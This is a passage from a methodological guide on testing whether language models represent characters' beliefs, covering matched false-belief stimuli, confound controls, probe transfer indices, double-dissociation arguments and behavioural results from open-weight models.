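To predict where Lena will look, the model can find her row in the table and read the entry, as it would for any other fact about her. Only the heading makes that entry a belief, so a good control keeps the entries and changes the heading to "Keeps a spare key in". The same control works for report sentences ("Lena keeps a spare key in the drawer"). If an internal component matters equally for both headings, it probably connects names with places. The spare-key table also tests whether the model can read tables at all, which researchers should check before interpreting a failure on the belief table.

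Single sentences make it easy to compare belief with other contexts that differ from the present facts. "Yesterday the phone was in the drawer" and "In the photograph, the phone is in the drawer" both give the phone a second location without involving anyone's mind. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, wrote matched sentences for nine such contexts, including beliefs, paintings, dreams and the past. They wrote four wordings for each context so that a result would not depend on one phrase.

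### A surprise that everyone sees

In an unexpected-event story, the surprise should come from how the event happens, not from anything a character doesn't know. The texts below all begin "The bag is next to the drawer. Lena puts the phone in the drawer and shuts the drawer." A sentence about Lena from the table's top row comes next, followed by an event from the left column. The texts all end "Marco shuts the drawer and zips the bag. Later Lena goes to get the phone from the".

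| Event | Lena sits down and keeps watch. | Lena sits down and falls asleep. |
|---|---|---|
| Marco opens the drawer, takes the phone out and puts it into the bag. | bag | drawer |
| Marco touches the drawer, which springs open and flings the phone into the bag. | bag | drawer |

In the unexpected-event story, the drawer flings the phone and Lena watches. Both people present see what happens, so neither is mistaken at the end. The other three texts let surprise and divergent belief vary independently, as in the experiment by Young, Dodell-Feder and Saxe. The two event sentences each have 14 words and begin with Marco doing something to the drawer.

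It is easy to reintroduce a false belief by accident. If the text says beforehand that Lena is sure the phone will stay where it is, the event makes that belief false. An absent colleague who left the phone in the drawer would also be mistaken about where it is. Conjuring tricks are a poor choice of event because they invite the reader to think about what the audience believes. The phrase "to Lena's surprise" is better left out because it draws attention to what she expected.

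Lena has already been surprised when the question comes, while Sally's surprise is still ahead. No rewriting can remove this one remaining difference from the Sally–Anne story.

### A list that everyone knows is wrong

For the outdated-representation items, a list on the wall can take the place of the mistaken person.

| Kind | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated list | According to the list, the phone is in the drawer and the plant is on the desk. Ravi, Lena and Marco move the phone to the bag and the plant to the shelf. They correct the entry for the plant and leave the entry for the phone. According to the list, the phone is in the | drawer |
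| Matched belief | According to Ravi, the phone is in the drawer and the plant is on the desk. Lena and Marco move the phone to the bag and the plant to the shelf. They tell Ravi about the plant and keep quiet about the phone. According to Ravi, the phone is in the | drawer |

Swapping "phone" and "plant" in the third sentence of either text changes the answer to "bag" without changing the set of words. This is another form of the earlier crossing, because every version contains an update and only its topic varies. It also gives Ravi a belief that doesn't depend on seeing anything. "According to" is a weak way to report a belief, as noted above, but it keeps the grammar of the two texts the same.

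Like the signpost in the previous section, the list is wrong about the present. Its advantage is that everyone in the story knows the entry is wrong, so nobody now believes it.

A photograph item is shorter: "Lena photographs the phone in the open drawer. Lena and Marco move the phone to the bag. In the photograph, the phone is in the". The answer is again "drawer". Including both kinds of item lets us test whether it matters that the list, unlike the photograph, is wrong about the present.

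Ravi is one of the people who move things in the list text, so that both texts have three people. Existing materials often lack this kind of matching. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a standard set of 10 belief stories and 10 photograph stories in which only the belief stories contain people. The larger LatentBeliefs set, from *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026), doesn't pair its belief items with its control items.

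### The matching checklist

These are the main properties to match within each pair and, as far as possible, between the sets.

| Property | How to match it | How to test the match |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Use the same number of words | Count the pieces into which the model splits each text |
| Agents and events | Keep the same people, and replace any action you remove with an irrelevant one | Ask someone who does not know the purpose to list both |
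| Mental verbs | Use "thinks" equally often, or avoid it everywhere | Count "thinks", "knows", "wants" and similar verbs |
| Negation | Avoid it, or attach it equally often to each place | Count "not" and "no", but also words such as "asleep" and "without" |
| Order of mention | Vary which place comes first and last | Score rules such as "name the last place" |
| Candidate answers | Name the same number of places, equally often | Score a rule that copies the most frequent place |
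| Predictability | Choose wordings that the model finds equally likely | Compute surprisal with the model under study |

A text's surprisal is higher when the model assigns it a lower probability. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the average surprisal is −(1/n) Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), in bits. If belief stories have higher surprisal than their controls, a component that responds to unlikely text will look like one that responds to beliefs. Rare words also raise surprisal, and "flings" is fairly rare, so the unexpected-event stories also need human ratings of how surprising the event is.

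People carry phones in bags more often than they put them in drawers, so a model may give "bag" a higher probability whatever Lena believes. To measure this preference, the researcher can delete the sentences about what Lena thinks or perceives and compare the probabilities again. Mirrored copies, in which the phone goes from the bag to the drawer, balance both the preference and the number of times each place appears across the set. The surprise texts need the counts balanced because they mention the drawer five times and the bag three times. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes the 192 passages of Trott and colleagues as mentioning each place twice.

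Checking the properties one by one can miss combinations of them, so the researcher should also train a baseline classifier that receives only the words. The simplest version takes the text's word counts x and predicts the answer from the sign of w·x + b. If two texts with opposite answers contain the same words the same number of times, x is identical for both, so the classifier gives them the same answer and scores 50% on the pair whatever its weights are. The pairs with exchanged beliefs have this property, as do the top two rows of the perception table. The surprise texts don't, because "asleep" appears only when the answer is the original place, so the classifier will solve them easily. They are useful for separating surprise from belief, but they can't show on their own that a model tracks beliefs.

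For the other sets, the score depends on how the researcher divides the texts between training and testing. All versions of a story should stay together. If one member of a pair is in training and the other in testing, the classifier may give the test version the training version's answer and score below 50%, which can hide a cue that would otherwise have raised its score. With 200 independent test texts, chance alone moves the score by about seven points in either direction, so a score of 65% is cause for concern but 55% is not.

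A second classifier should also receive word order. It could solve the perception pairs from four-word sequences such as "watching when Marco moves". The items are still sound, because anyone tracking Lena's belief needs to know which event she watched, but the test texts should use different wordings from the training texts so that a memorised phrase is not enough.

### Regularities in early generated sets

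Researchers began generating false-belief stories with programs because there were too few hand-written ones to train a model on, but the programs also produced regularities that a model could learn instead of the task. Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote grammars, sets of rules that assemble sentences from lists of people, objects and actions, for three kinds of story. Two are the true-belief and false-belief kitchen stories. In the third, a second-order false-belief story, Sally comes back and finds the milk after Anne has left, so Anne is wrong about what Sally thinks. The three kinds of story have different lengths in the printed examples.

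| Question | True belief, four sentences | False belief, five sentences | Second-order false belief, seven sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally searches? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

A system could fill in this whole table by reading the question and counting the sentences. Nematzadeh and colleagues made one version of the data with a single task per story and another with several tasks per story, which makes counting harder. Every episode in the second version is still built from the same few sentence patterns.

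They did remove at least one cue on purpose. In their stories, anyone who enters a room knows where everything is, as if the fridge and pantry were transparent. This assumption is unrealistic, but without it the second-order story would need a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry", and a model could learn to give a fixed answer whenever that sentence appeared.

One of their experiments shows that the trained models depended little on beliefs. A memory network, an early question-answering model that stores a story sentence by sentence, often failed the question about where Sally would look. Nematzadeh and colleagues then changed the data so that this question had the same answer in both kinds of false-belief story, which made some of the answers wrong. The network learned this incorrect rule easily, and its median accuracy rose to nearly 100% in every condition. Its earlier difficulty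 was in giving different answers to two similar templates.

A year later, Le, Boureau and Nickel introduced a replacement called ToMi in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*. Their program tracks every character's beliefs as it generates a story and uses them to classify the story. It discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers of all three kinds. ToMi also varies the order of the sentences and adds irrelevant characters and remarks. Balancing the numbers stops a model from doing well by always guessing the most common kind of story, but a model can still learn what each kind looks like.

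Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, found that this was still possible. ToMi has only six types of sentence, each with set wording, and a limited number of orders in which they can appear. After training on 6,000 ToMi examples, a version of GPT-3 scored 98.5% on the test. Sclar and colleagues then arranged the same types of sentence into three new kinds of story, and its score fell sharply:

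| New story | Trained GPT-3 | GPT-4 without training on ToMi |
|---|---|---|
| Two false-belief stories joined together | 51% | 58% |
| Three active characters | 68% | 62% |
| Four containers and several moves | 32% | 97% |

The new stories are longer and more complicated, which probably explains some of the fall. But GPT-4 did well on the four-container stories, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the 32%. The trained model had learned the structure of ToMi's stories.

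ToMi also has problems with its answers, because its stories often don't make clear which room a container is in. In one story, Ethan and Oliver are in the front yard and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. Sclar and colleagues asked 20 people where Ethan thinks the object is. 80% gave the official answer, the basket, when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry, presumably because pantries are usually near kitchens and Ethan might have seen the move. They remedied this by adding a sentence that gives each container's location, which is why several of the phone texts begin by putting the bag next to the drawer.

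### BigToM's templates and control events

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) tried to combine the control of a template with more varied stories. They first wrote a causal template, a list of blanks linked by cause and effect. The first blanks describe a person in a particular setting who wants something, perceives an object in a certain state and forms a belief about it. An event then changes the object, and the person may or may not notice. The last blanks describe what the person would do in each case.

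GPT-4 read three examples and then filled in each blank with one sentence. In one story, the pearl diver Mei spots an oyster that looks as if it holds a pearl, and an octopus opens the oyster to reveal that it is empty. Mei will search for another oyster if she notices the octopus, and dive down to collect this one if she doesn't.

The researchers could then assemble different tests from the same sentences. The question can ask what Mei believes given what she noticed, what she will do next, or what she believes given what she did. The tests also vary in whether she notices the event, whether the story states her initial belief, and whether the event changes the oyster. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 conditions, and a 25th asks only what she believes at the start. With 200 completed templates, there are 5,000 items.

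As a control, BigToM uses events that change nothing. In Mei's story, a school of colourful fish swims past, and she sees them in one version and does not notice them in the other. Her belief about the oyster should be the same in both versions. A model that changed its answer depending on whether Mei noticed the fish would be reacting to perception in general.

This is close to the crossed design above, except that the irrelevant event replaces the relevant one, so the text contains only one plausible answer. In a printed control item, the baker Naveen has preheated his oven and listens to a street musician. The question is whether he believes the oven is still hot or has cooled in a power outage. The story never mentions an outage, so a model can reject that option without considering Naveen's beliefs. Putting both events into every story would prevent this.

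A model could also get the right answer by overlooking the octopus. It would then answer as if the oyster still held a pearl, which is what an unaware Mei believes. To guard against this, Gandhi and colleagues give credit for a false-belief item only if the model also answers the matching true-belief item correctly.

Two of the paper's authors checked 100 templates and judged that 92% and 96% of the stories followed the assigned structure. Smaller flaws are harder to catch this way. GPT-4 was instructed not to mention the main character in the sentence about the event, but in Noor's story that sentence says the coworker swaps the milk while Noor is busy with something else. The sentence is in both versions of the story, so both hint at a false belief, even the one in which Noor sees the swap.

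Testing GPT-4 on stories it wrote is also somewhat circular. Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 write a second set, and GPT-4 scored about as well on it. This suggests that the circularity didn't inflate GPT-4's accuracy much, but it doesn't show whether the items are equally predictable across conditions, which matters more for experiments on a model's internal activations.

### Is there a published set with every condition?

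None of the sets examined contains all four kinds of item, though the search was not exhaustive. The broadest, *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), has 8,513 items in Chinese and English across 46 tasks, which were either adapted from psychology or newly designed. Every item is a scene with multiple-choice questions, which leaves little room for beliefs without a story. Its "Unexpected Outcome Task" can't serve as a surprise control because Tong and colleagues rewrote the original task, which was about unusual emotions, to test false beliefs.

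LatentBeliefs lists conditions for false beliefs, desires, and outdated photographs or timetables, but none for storyless beliefs or unexpected events. BigToM's templates may be the most practical starting point for a complete set. Each template already has an irrelevant event and sentences in which the character does or does not perceive it, so the crossed perception items need little new writing. Researchers would still have to write all the items for storyless beliefs, unexpected events and outdated lists.

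## Which patterns of transfer and failure would support a belief-specific representation

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on ordinary stories like Sally–Anne, and it distinguishes the half in which the character is mistaken at the end with 95% accuracy. The probe may be detecting the mistake, but the two halves also differ in who was in the room and in some of the wording. The researcher can test this by running the same probe, without refitting it, on the stimulus sets described in the previous section. If it still works on a set, those texts probably share whatever it detects.

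### Five explanations for a successful probe

The probe's two labels are "the person in question is mistaken" and "the person in question is not mistaken". It could be telling them apart by detecting any of these:

- Belief: this person holds a divergent belief.
- Story structure: someone was away when something changed.
- Surprise: events departed from what a reader would expect.
- Departure from reality: something in the text, whether a person, a list or a signpost, represents the situation wrongly.
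- Wording: certain words or phrases happen to appear when somebody is mistaken.

Surprise is strictly part of story structure, but it needs its own entry because a probe could detect either one without the other.

None of the sets so far changes who was present while keeping the final belief the same. A pair of texts that differ only in the order of two sentences does this. One text reads "Lena leaves the room. Marco moves the phone to the bag. Lena comes back and Marco tells her where the phone is." The other swaps the first two sentences, so Lena is there for the move and leaves afterwards. She knows where the phone is at the end of both texts, but she is briefly mistaken in the first, so the researcher should read the activations after the last sentence.

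In this table, "yes" means that the probe should still work if the explanation at the top of the column is correct.

| Texts the probe has to tell apart | Belief | Story structure | Surprise | Departure from reality | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief and true-belief stories in new words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed-story pairs: Lena is mistaken, or Ravi is | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
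| Storyless belief items: Lena is mistaken, or Ravi is | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Told-afterwards stories: Lena is away for the move, or present | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unexpected-event stories: the drawer flings the phone, or Marco carries it | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outdated lists: the phone's entry is wrong, or the plant's | No | No | No | Yes | No |

A set separates two explanations when their entries in its row differ. Four of the sets each separate one explanation from all the others: stories in new words do this for wording, told-afterwards stories for story structure, unexpected-event stories for surprise, and outdated lists for departure from reality. Fixed-story pairs and storyless items both separate belief from story structure, surprise and wording, and they also separate departure from reality from those three.

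Only the outdated lists distinguish a probe that tracks belief from one that tracks any departure from reality. Without them or a similar control, a study cannot show that a probe is belief-specific, no matter how many other stimulus sets it includes.

The table also applies to experiments that swap a subspace (a small group of directions in the activations) between the two texts of a pair, then ask the model a question whose answer differs between the texts. For the told-afterwards stories, the question might be whether Lena was in the room when the phone moved, and for the unexpected events, it might be whether the drawer worked normally.

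### The transfer index

Real results are rarely all or nothing, since a probe can combine several cues. The transfer index puts them on a common scale:

transfer index = (cross-set effect − random floor) / (within-set effect − random floor)

The researcher measures the within-set effect on new texts of the kind used for fitting, and the cross-set effect on texts from another set. For a probe, the effect is its accuracy, and the floor is 50% for two equally common labels. For a swap, the effect is the share of texts in which the answer changes as intended, and the floor is that share when the researcher swaps a random subspace of the same size. An index of 0 means that the fitted subspace did no better on the other set than a random one, and an index of 1 means that it worked as well there as on its own set. Steele and colleagues report their results in this form.

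The floor set by random directions can be surprisingly high. In one experiment, swapping a single random direction produced the intended colour 58% of the time. In another, pushing the activations along each of three random directions at the same layer gave rates from 2% to 57%. A single random direction is therefore a poor floor, and an average over many is much safer.

The results below are invented. The subspace comes from false-belief stories, where swapping it changes 90% of answers. Random subspaces change 30% of answers on every set, so the denominator is 90 − 30 = 60 percentage points.

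| Target set | Answers changed | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories in new words | 87% | 57/60 = 0.95 |
| Fixed-story pairs | 81% | 51/60 = 0.85 |
| Storyless belief items | 75% | 45/60 = 0.75 |
| Told-afterwards stories | 33% | 3/60 = 0.05 |
| Unexpected-event stories | 36% | 6/60 = 0.10 |
| Outdated lists | 72% | 42/60 = 0.70 |
| Outdated photographs | 42% | 12/60 = 0.20 |

The subspace most likely represents incorrect information about where the phone is now, whether that information is in a person's belief or on an outdated list. It works nearly as well on outdated lists as on beliefs presented without a story. The low figure for photographs, which are not wrong about the present, also fits this reading. Taken alone, the first five rows look like excellent evidence for belief, because the subspace works without the original wording and without a story, and does almost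 nothing when only the structure or the surprise changes.

The index becomes unreliable when the within-set effect is close to the floor. If the within-set effect were 35% and the floor 30%, a change of one percentage point in the cross-set effect would move the index by 0.2.

### When a failure to transfer means little

A probe fitted on stories may fail on tables because the change of format alters the activations so much. To check this, one can fit a new probe or subspace on the tables themselves. If that also fails, the story probe's failure is not evidence about belief. If it succeeds, its performance is a ceiling for the tables. For example, if the story subspace changes 48% of answers about tables, and the within-set effect is the 90% from stories, the index is (48 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 0.30. If a subspace fitted on tables changes only 54%, then (48 − 30)/(54 − 30) = 0.75 is a fairer figure.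 A second check is to fit a probe for something other than belief, such as where the phone really is, and test it across the same change of format. If that probe transfers and the belief probe does not, the format is probably not the cause.

A model may also be unable to do the new task. Steele and colleagues tested models on a rule that gives blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Pythia-2.8B performed near chance at predicting who would get the object, so they treated its results on that task as uninterpretable. For an experiment about a painting of a photograph, they required at least 80% accuracy on every question before running any swaps, and rewrote the prompt when the model fell short.

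Using too few templates overstates a probe's accuracy on its own set, which makes its transfer to other sets look worse by comparison. With one sentence pattern for each kind of context, probes recovered the colour in a painting, a belief or a dream with 89–95% accuracy. With four patterns for each, accuracy was 69–84%, against 25% for guessing. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing both within-set accuracy and transfer on templates that were not used to fit the probe. Error bars should also reflect that a thousand texts from three templates are closer to three independent observations than to a thousand.

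Unequal difficulty can hide transfer as well. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a belief question with 60% probability and to a question about a surprise with 99.9%. An intervention that shifts the log odds by 2 against the right answer lowers the first probability to 17% and the second only to 99.3%. Only the belief answer changes, even though both log odds shifted equally. Researchers should match the question sets by the model's confidence and report the shift in log odds along with the number of changed answers.

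Researchers can easily choose a flattering threshold after seeing the results. Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism, and one of their models averaged 0.71, with individual runs above and below 0.7. A claim that something does not transfer needs its own threshold, because a non-significant difference from the floor may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect one.

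An equivalence test is designed for such claims. The researcher first chooses the largest index that would be too small to matter, say 0.2. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, the researcher can claim that there is no meaningful transfer. Take the 36% for unexpected-event stories in the invented table. With 50 independent texts, the interval for the index runs from about −0.09 to 0.29, so the claim fails. With 200 texts it runs from 0.01 to 0.19, so there is some transfer, but less than the limit. (Both intervals treat the floor and the within-set effect as exactly known. Real ones would be wider.)

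Steele and colleagues argue less formally for a related claim, that models do not distinguish belief from other departures from reality. Their probes transferred better within broad classes of context than between them, by 16 to 37 percentage points, and belief showed no extra separation from hypotheticals. An extra separation of that size should have been visible, but a smaller one might have been missed, and they call the result evidence rather than proof.

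### Transfer that works in only one direction

A probe fitted on storyless items may work on stories while a probe fitted on stories fails on storyless items. This asymmetry can arise even when the model represents belief identically in both. Let b be 1 if Lena is mistaken and −1 if she isn't, and let s be 1 if she was away during the move and −1 if she was there. Suppose the activations are

h = b·u + 2s·v

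where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. In ordinary false-belief stories, b and s always agree. A simple probe takes the difference between the average activations for the two labels, which here points along w = u + 2v. For any text, its score is

w·h = b + 4s

Nobody leaves in a storyless item, so s is always −1. The score is −3 when Lena is mistaken and −5 when she isn't. Both scores are negative, so the probe classifies every item as "not mistaken" and is right half the time. A probe fitted on the storyless items uses only u. Its score on a story is b, so it classifies every story correctly.

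The probe fitted on stories fails here because it also learned to detect absence. It still ranks the storyless items correctly, and moving its threshold from 0 to −4 would give perfect accuracy. Refitting only the threshold is a quick check to run before reporting that a probe does not transfer.

Asymmetry can also vary between models. Steele and colleagues compared colours stated in a text with colours the reader has to infer, both in hypothetical situations. In one model, a subspace fitted on stated colours had 33% of its usual effect on inferred ones, while one fitted on inferred colours had 86% of its usual effect on stated ones. In a second model, transfer was about equal in both directions. They draw no conclusion from the direction of the asymmetry, which seems right. Studies should still report both directions, since an average would hide a cue like Lena's absence.

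### Cross-condition generalisation

Silvia Bernardi and colleagues introduced a related measure, cross-condition generalisation performance, in 2020, using recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys responded to images under two sets of rules, which switched without a signal. To see whether brain activity represented the current rules in a general way, the researchers fitted a classifier on some combinations of image and rules and tested it on others. The measure is the classifier's average accuracy over the different ways of leaving combinations out.

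An ordinary test split does not show that a representation is belief-specific. If every combination appears in both the training and the test data, a classifier can succeed by learning each one separately.

The measure helps separate what Lena believes from whether she is mistaken. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish "Lena thinks drawer" from "Lena thinks bag", using only texts in which the phone is in the bag. The researcher then tests it on texts in which the phone is in the drawer. A probe that detects the content of her belief should score 100%. A probe that detects whether she is mistaken will score 0%, because "drawer" was the mistaken belief in training and is the correct one in the test. A probe that detects only something unrelated to either should score about 50%.

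Cross-condition generalisation compares combinations of variables within one crossed set, whereas the transfer index compares sets that can differ in format and subject. Like any probe result, a high score doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### From one probe to a double dissociation

If swapping the belief subspace changes answers about beliefs but not answers about story structure, that is only half of a double dissociation, because answers about story structure may just be hard to change. The other half requires a second subspace, fitted on the told-afterwards stories. Swapping this second subspace should change the answer about whether Lena was in the room but not answers about beliefs.

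Steele and colleagues found a double dissociation of this form in their sorting task. They trained one subspace to change the colour that the model Qwen2.5-3B reported, and another to change the person who would receive the object.

| Subspace | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the colour question | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on the recipient question | 32% | 100% |

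Both answers depend on the object's colour, yet the model can name a new colour while still naming the old recipient. The result was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where intervening on the colour subspace also changed the recipient 49% of the time. The task doesn't involve beliefs, but a separation between belief and story structure would show the same pattern.

### Do double dissociations reveal separate mechanisms?

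Neuropsychologists have argued about this inference for decades. In the 1960s, a leading theory held that new memories reach long-term storage only through short-term memory. According to Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010), a philosopher's defence of the method, when Tim Shallice first heard of the patient K.F., who had poor short-term memory but could still learn, he replied that this was theoretically impossible. Together, the cases of K.F. and H.M. shifted support towards theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

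Shallice later showed that a loose definition of double dissociation allows false positives. If belief and surprise questions depend on one shared resource, a small ablation might leave the model with 95% accuracy on belief and 70% on surprise, and a large one might leave it with 20% and 40%. The model scores higher on belief than on surprise after the small ablation and lower after the large one, which looks like a double dissociation. But the large ablation did more harm to both tasks, and the same figures would appear if accuracy simply declined at different rates on the two tasks. Shallice's remedy was to compare the two cases on each task, and to require that one do better on the first task and the other do better on the second.

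Using a double dissociation to rule out a single shared resource assumes that losing some of the resource never improves performance. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation. Suppose a language model has a general tendency to answer with an object's earlier location. Strengthening this tendency improves accuracy on false-belief stories and lowers it on unexpected-event stories, where the right answer is the new location. Weakening it does the reverse. The two interventions would produce a crossover without changing anything specific to belief.

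Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern, the reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define it as two findings together: performance on both tasks rises between one pair of conditions, and performance on one rises while the other falls between another pair. These invented accuracies meet the definition:

| Condition | False-belief stories | Unexpected-event stories |
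|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 95% | 95% |
| Random noise in all activations | 60% | 60% |
| Intervention A | 50% | 94% |
| Intervention B | 94% | 52% |

Accuracy on both tasks is higher without the noise, but between A and B it rises on one task and falls on the other. A single process can't produce both findings if accuracy on each task always rises, or always falls, as that process gets stronger.

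The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because it only requires two processes of some kind. The noise level and the tendency to give the earlier location could together produce this whole table. A better defence is to balance the answers within each task, so that the earlier location is right in half the texts. Kadlec and van Rooij also show that the two processes need not vary independently. If one process has strength p, the other has strength −p², and performance is their sum, then performance rises until p reaches 0.5 and falls after that. This can produce a reversed association even though the first process fully determines the second.

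A deeper objection is that a double dissociation doesn't require separate components. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) simulated brain damage in a network that read words aloud through their meanings. One set of connections produced a rough meaning and another cleaned it up, and both worked on every word. As Davies recounts, removing 20% of the first set mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of the clean-up connections impaired the reading of concrete words more. The network had no component dedicated to either kind of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, and training had made the clean-up stronger for them.

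Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), considers his disagreement with Plaut largely one of terminology. He warns that some early demonstrations used networks so small that single units acted as modules. But he accepts that general damage to one distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity both make words resistant to damage. Language models probably see many more false-belief stories than tables of beliefs, so frequency could similarly confound a dissociation between these two stimulus sets.

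Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute apparent double dissociations in a single-route network to the tails of a bell curve. Plunkett and a colleague later trained such a network to form plurals and past tenses, then removed a random 1% of the connections from each of 13,720 copies. By a strict definition, 126 copies lost the irregular verbs and kept the regular ones, and one copy did the opposite. Two copies picked at random would form a double dissociation only about 1.3 times in a million, but someone who searches thousands of ablations for the two most extreme results can find one.

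Other critics found the method circular because researchers who expect separate modules look for patients with pure deficits. When a case turns out to be mixed, they tighten the criteria and look for a purer one, so the number of supposed modules keeps growing. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* uses a simple electrical system whose structure is known. Damaging its parts one by one shows that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's modules.

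Davies accepts that a double dissociation proves nothing by itself, but he treats it as evidence for whichever theory makes it more probable. In his invented example, the probability that two patients show a double dissociation is 0.001 if there is one mechanism and 0.0255 if there are two, so the finding favours two by a factor of 25.5. If the patients' injuries are also known to be in different places, the factor rises to 50.5, because separate mechanisms may well be in separate places. Chater denies that double dissociation is a generally reliable way to uncover cognitive structure, but even he allows that particular deficits can challenge particular theories.

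Several of these problems are smaller for language models. Two patients have different brains, and nobody knows exactly what either brain was like before the injury. In a model, both interventions act on the same weights, at places the researcher chose. The researcher can also run each intervention at several strengths, which exposes the false double dissociations Shallice described. Choosing interventions on one group of texts and testing them on another addresses results that are extreme only by chance, and fixing the stimulus sets in advance keeps the researcher from endlessly searching for purer ones.

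Swaps have a further advantage over any kind of damage because they predict a particular answer. Damage to a shared resource explains why a model makes more errors, but does not easily explain why it names the exact place that matches Lena's belief in the other text. Four places are better than two, because with only two, any error would match the prediction.

Plaut's objection still applies, because a language model is also a distributed network in which the same connections may serve many tasks. A double dissociation between belief and story structure would show that the model has signals for each that can vary separately, but not that it has a belief module. Davies also cautions that evidence favouring two mechanisms over one may not favour two mechanisms over every other theory. One rival theory is that the model represents departure from reality rather than belief, since a subspace shared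 by beliefs and outdated lists would also dissociate from story structure. A claim about belief specifically needs another double dissociation, in which one intervention changes answers about what Ravi thinks but not about what is written on the list, and a second does the opposite.

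## Behavioural tests that change the belief and keep the story

Before looking for a record of Lena's belief inside a model, a researcher should check that the model's answers change when her belief does. If the model names the same place whatever she believes, an ablation or a swap has no belief-dependent answer to disrupt. The check has to include true-belief stories, because a model that always names an object's original place scores 100% on false-belief stories alone.

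### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

Trott and colleagues wrote 192 passages for their 2023 study of GPT-3, and these have become a common test of this kind. They wrote new stories so that GPT-3 could not have memorised them. In one, Sean puts his book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. In the true-belief version, Sean watches Anna move the book to the basket, then goes to the kitchen. In the false-belief version, he goes to the kitchen first, and Anna moves the book while he is away. In both versions, he comes back wanting to read.

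This is nearly a fixed-story pair. Sean leaves and returns in both versions, so his departure alone does not indicate the answer. The versions differ in whether he leaves before or after the move, and in a few words such as "watches". In at least one other story, the false-belief version contains a negation that the true-belief version lacks (Ed "doesn't see" Seana move the keys).

The 16 versions of each story vary what the character saw, the order of the two places, and whether the ending uses "thinks" or "goes to get". The last two are controls described in the first section. The set therefore meets several requirements of the matching checklist.

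As in the phone stories, L measures a model's preference, which here is log P(original place) − log P(new place). The model is right if L is positive when Sean missed the move and negative when he saw it. A model can be sensitive to what Sean saw without being accurate. If L is 3 when he missed the move and 1 when he saw it, the difference is in the right direction, but the model chooses the original place in both cases and is right in only one.

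The human score of 82.7% comes from 613 of the 1,156 people Trott and colleagues recruited online. Each person read one passage, completed the last sentence, and then said where the object had been at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded 513 people who got at least one of these locations wrong, and a few more for other reasons. Without any exclusions, accuracy was 55.8%. Among answers that named one of the two places, it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. The researchers had fixed the exclusion rules in advance, and three-quarters of the wrong answers to the two factual questions named neither place, which suggests inattention. So 82.7% is probably the better estimate, but it describes only people who had shown that they followed the events.

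### Results from 41 models

The earlier test covered only one model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* therefore repeats the test on 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They come from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5.

After correction for the number of tests, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to whether the character had seen the move, all in the right direction. Average accuracy was only 56.4%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3.

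Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor extra training to follow instructions had a significant effect. One exception to the size trend was OLMo 2, whose 32-billion-parameter version did not beat the 13-billion one. Seven bigger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what the character saw, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. Rephrasing the passages as questions raised the average accuracy of instruction-trained models from 59.4% to 62% but did not help the best ones.

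The researchers also wanted to find out how much of people's behaviour the statistics of language could explain. They predicted each person's answer from a language model's L, the wording of the last sentence and the order of mention. They then added a further predictor, whether the character had seen the move. This improved the prediction for all 41 models, so L had not captured everything that people took from that fact. At best, L alone accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another.

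The wording of the last sentence gave a different result. People, like GPT-3, were more likely to choose the original place after "thinks" than after "goes to get". The size of this effect in people was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. Exposure to language could therefore explain how people react to "thinks", but it does not yet explain how strongly they react to what Sean saw. The sample leaves out the leading commercial models, and a better language model might react as strongly as people do.

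### How much depends on the word "thinks"?

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models and found that the wording could matter more than the belief. Models did better on false-belief passages and worse on true-belief ones after "thinks", and the pattern reversed after "goes to get".

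The figures for OLMo 2 at the end of its main training show how large this effect can be. The table gives the share of passages on which the model preferred the original place, calculated from the published accuracies. A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would prefer the original place on 100% of passages where the character missed the move and 0% of passages where the character saw it.

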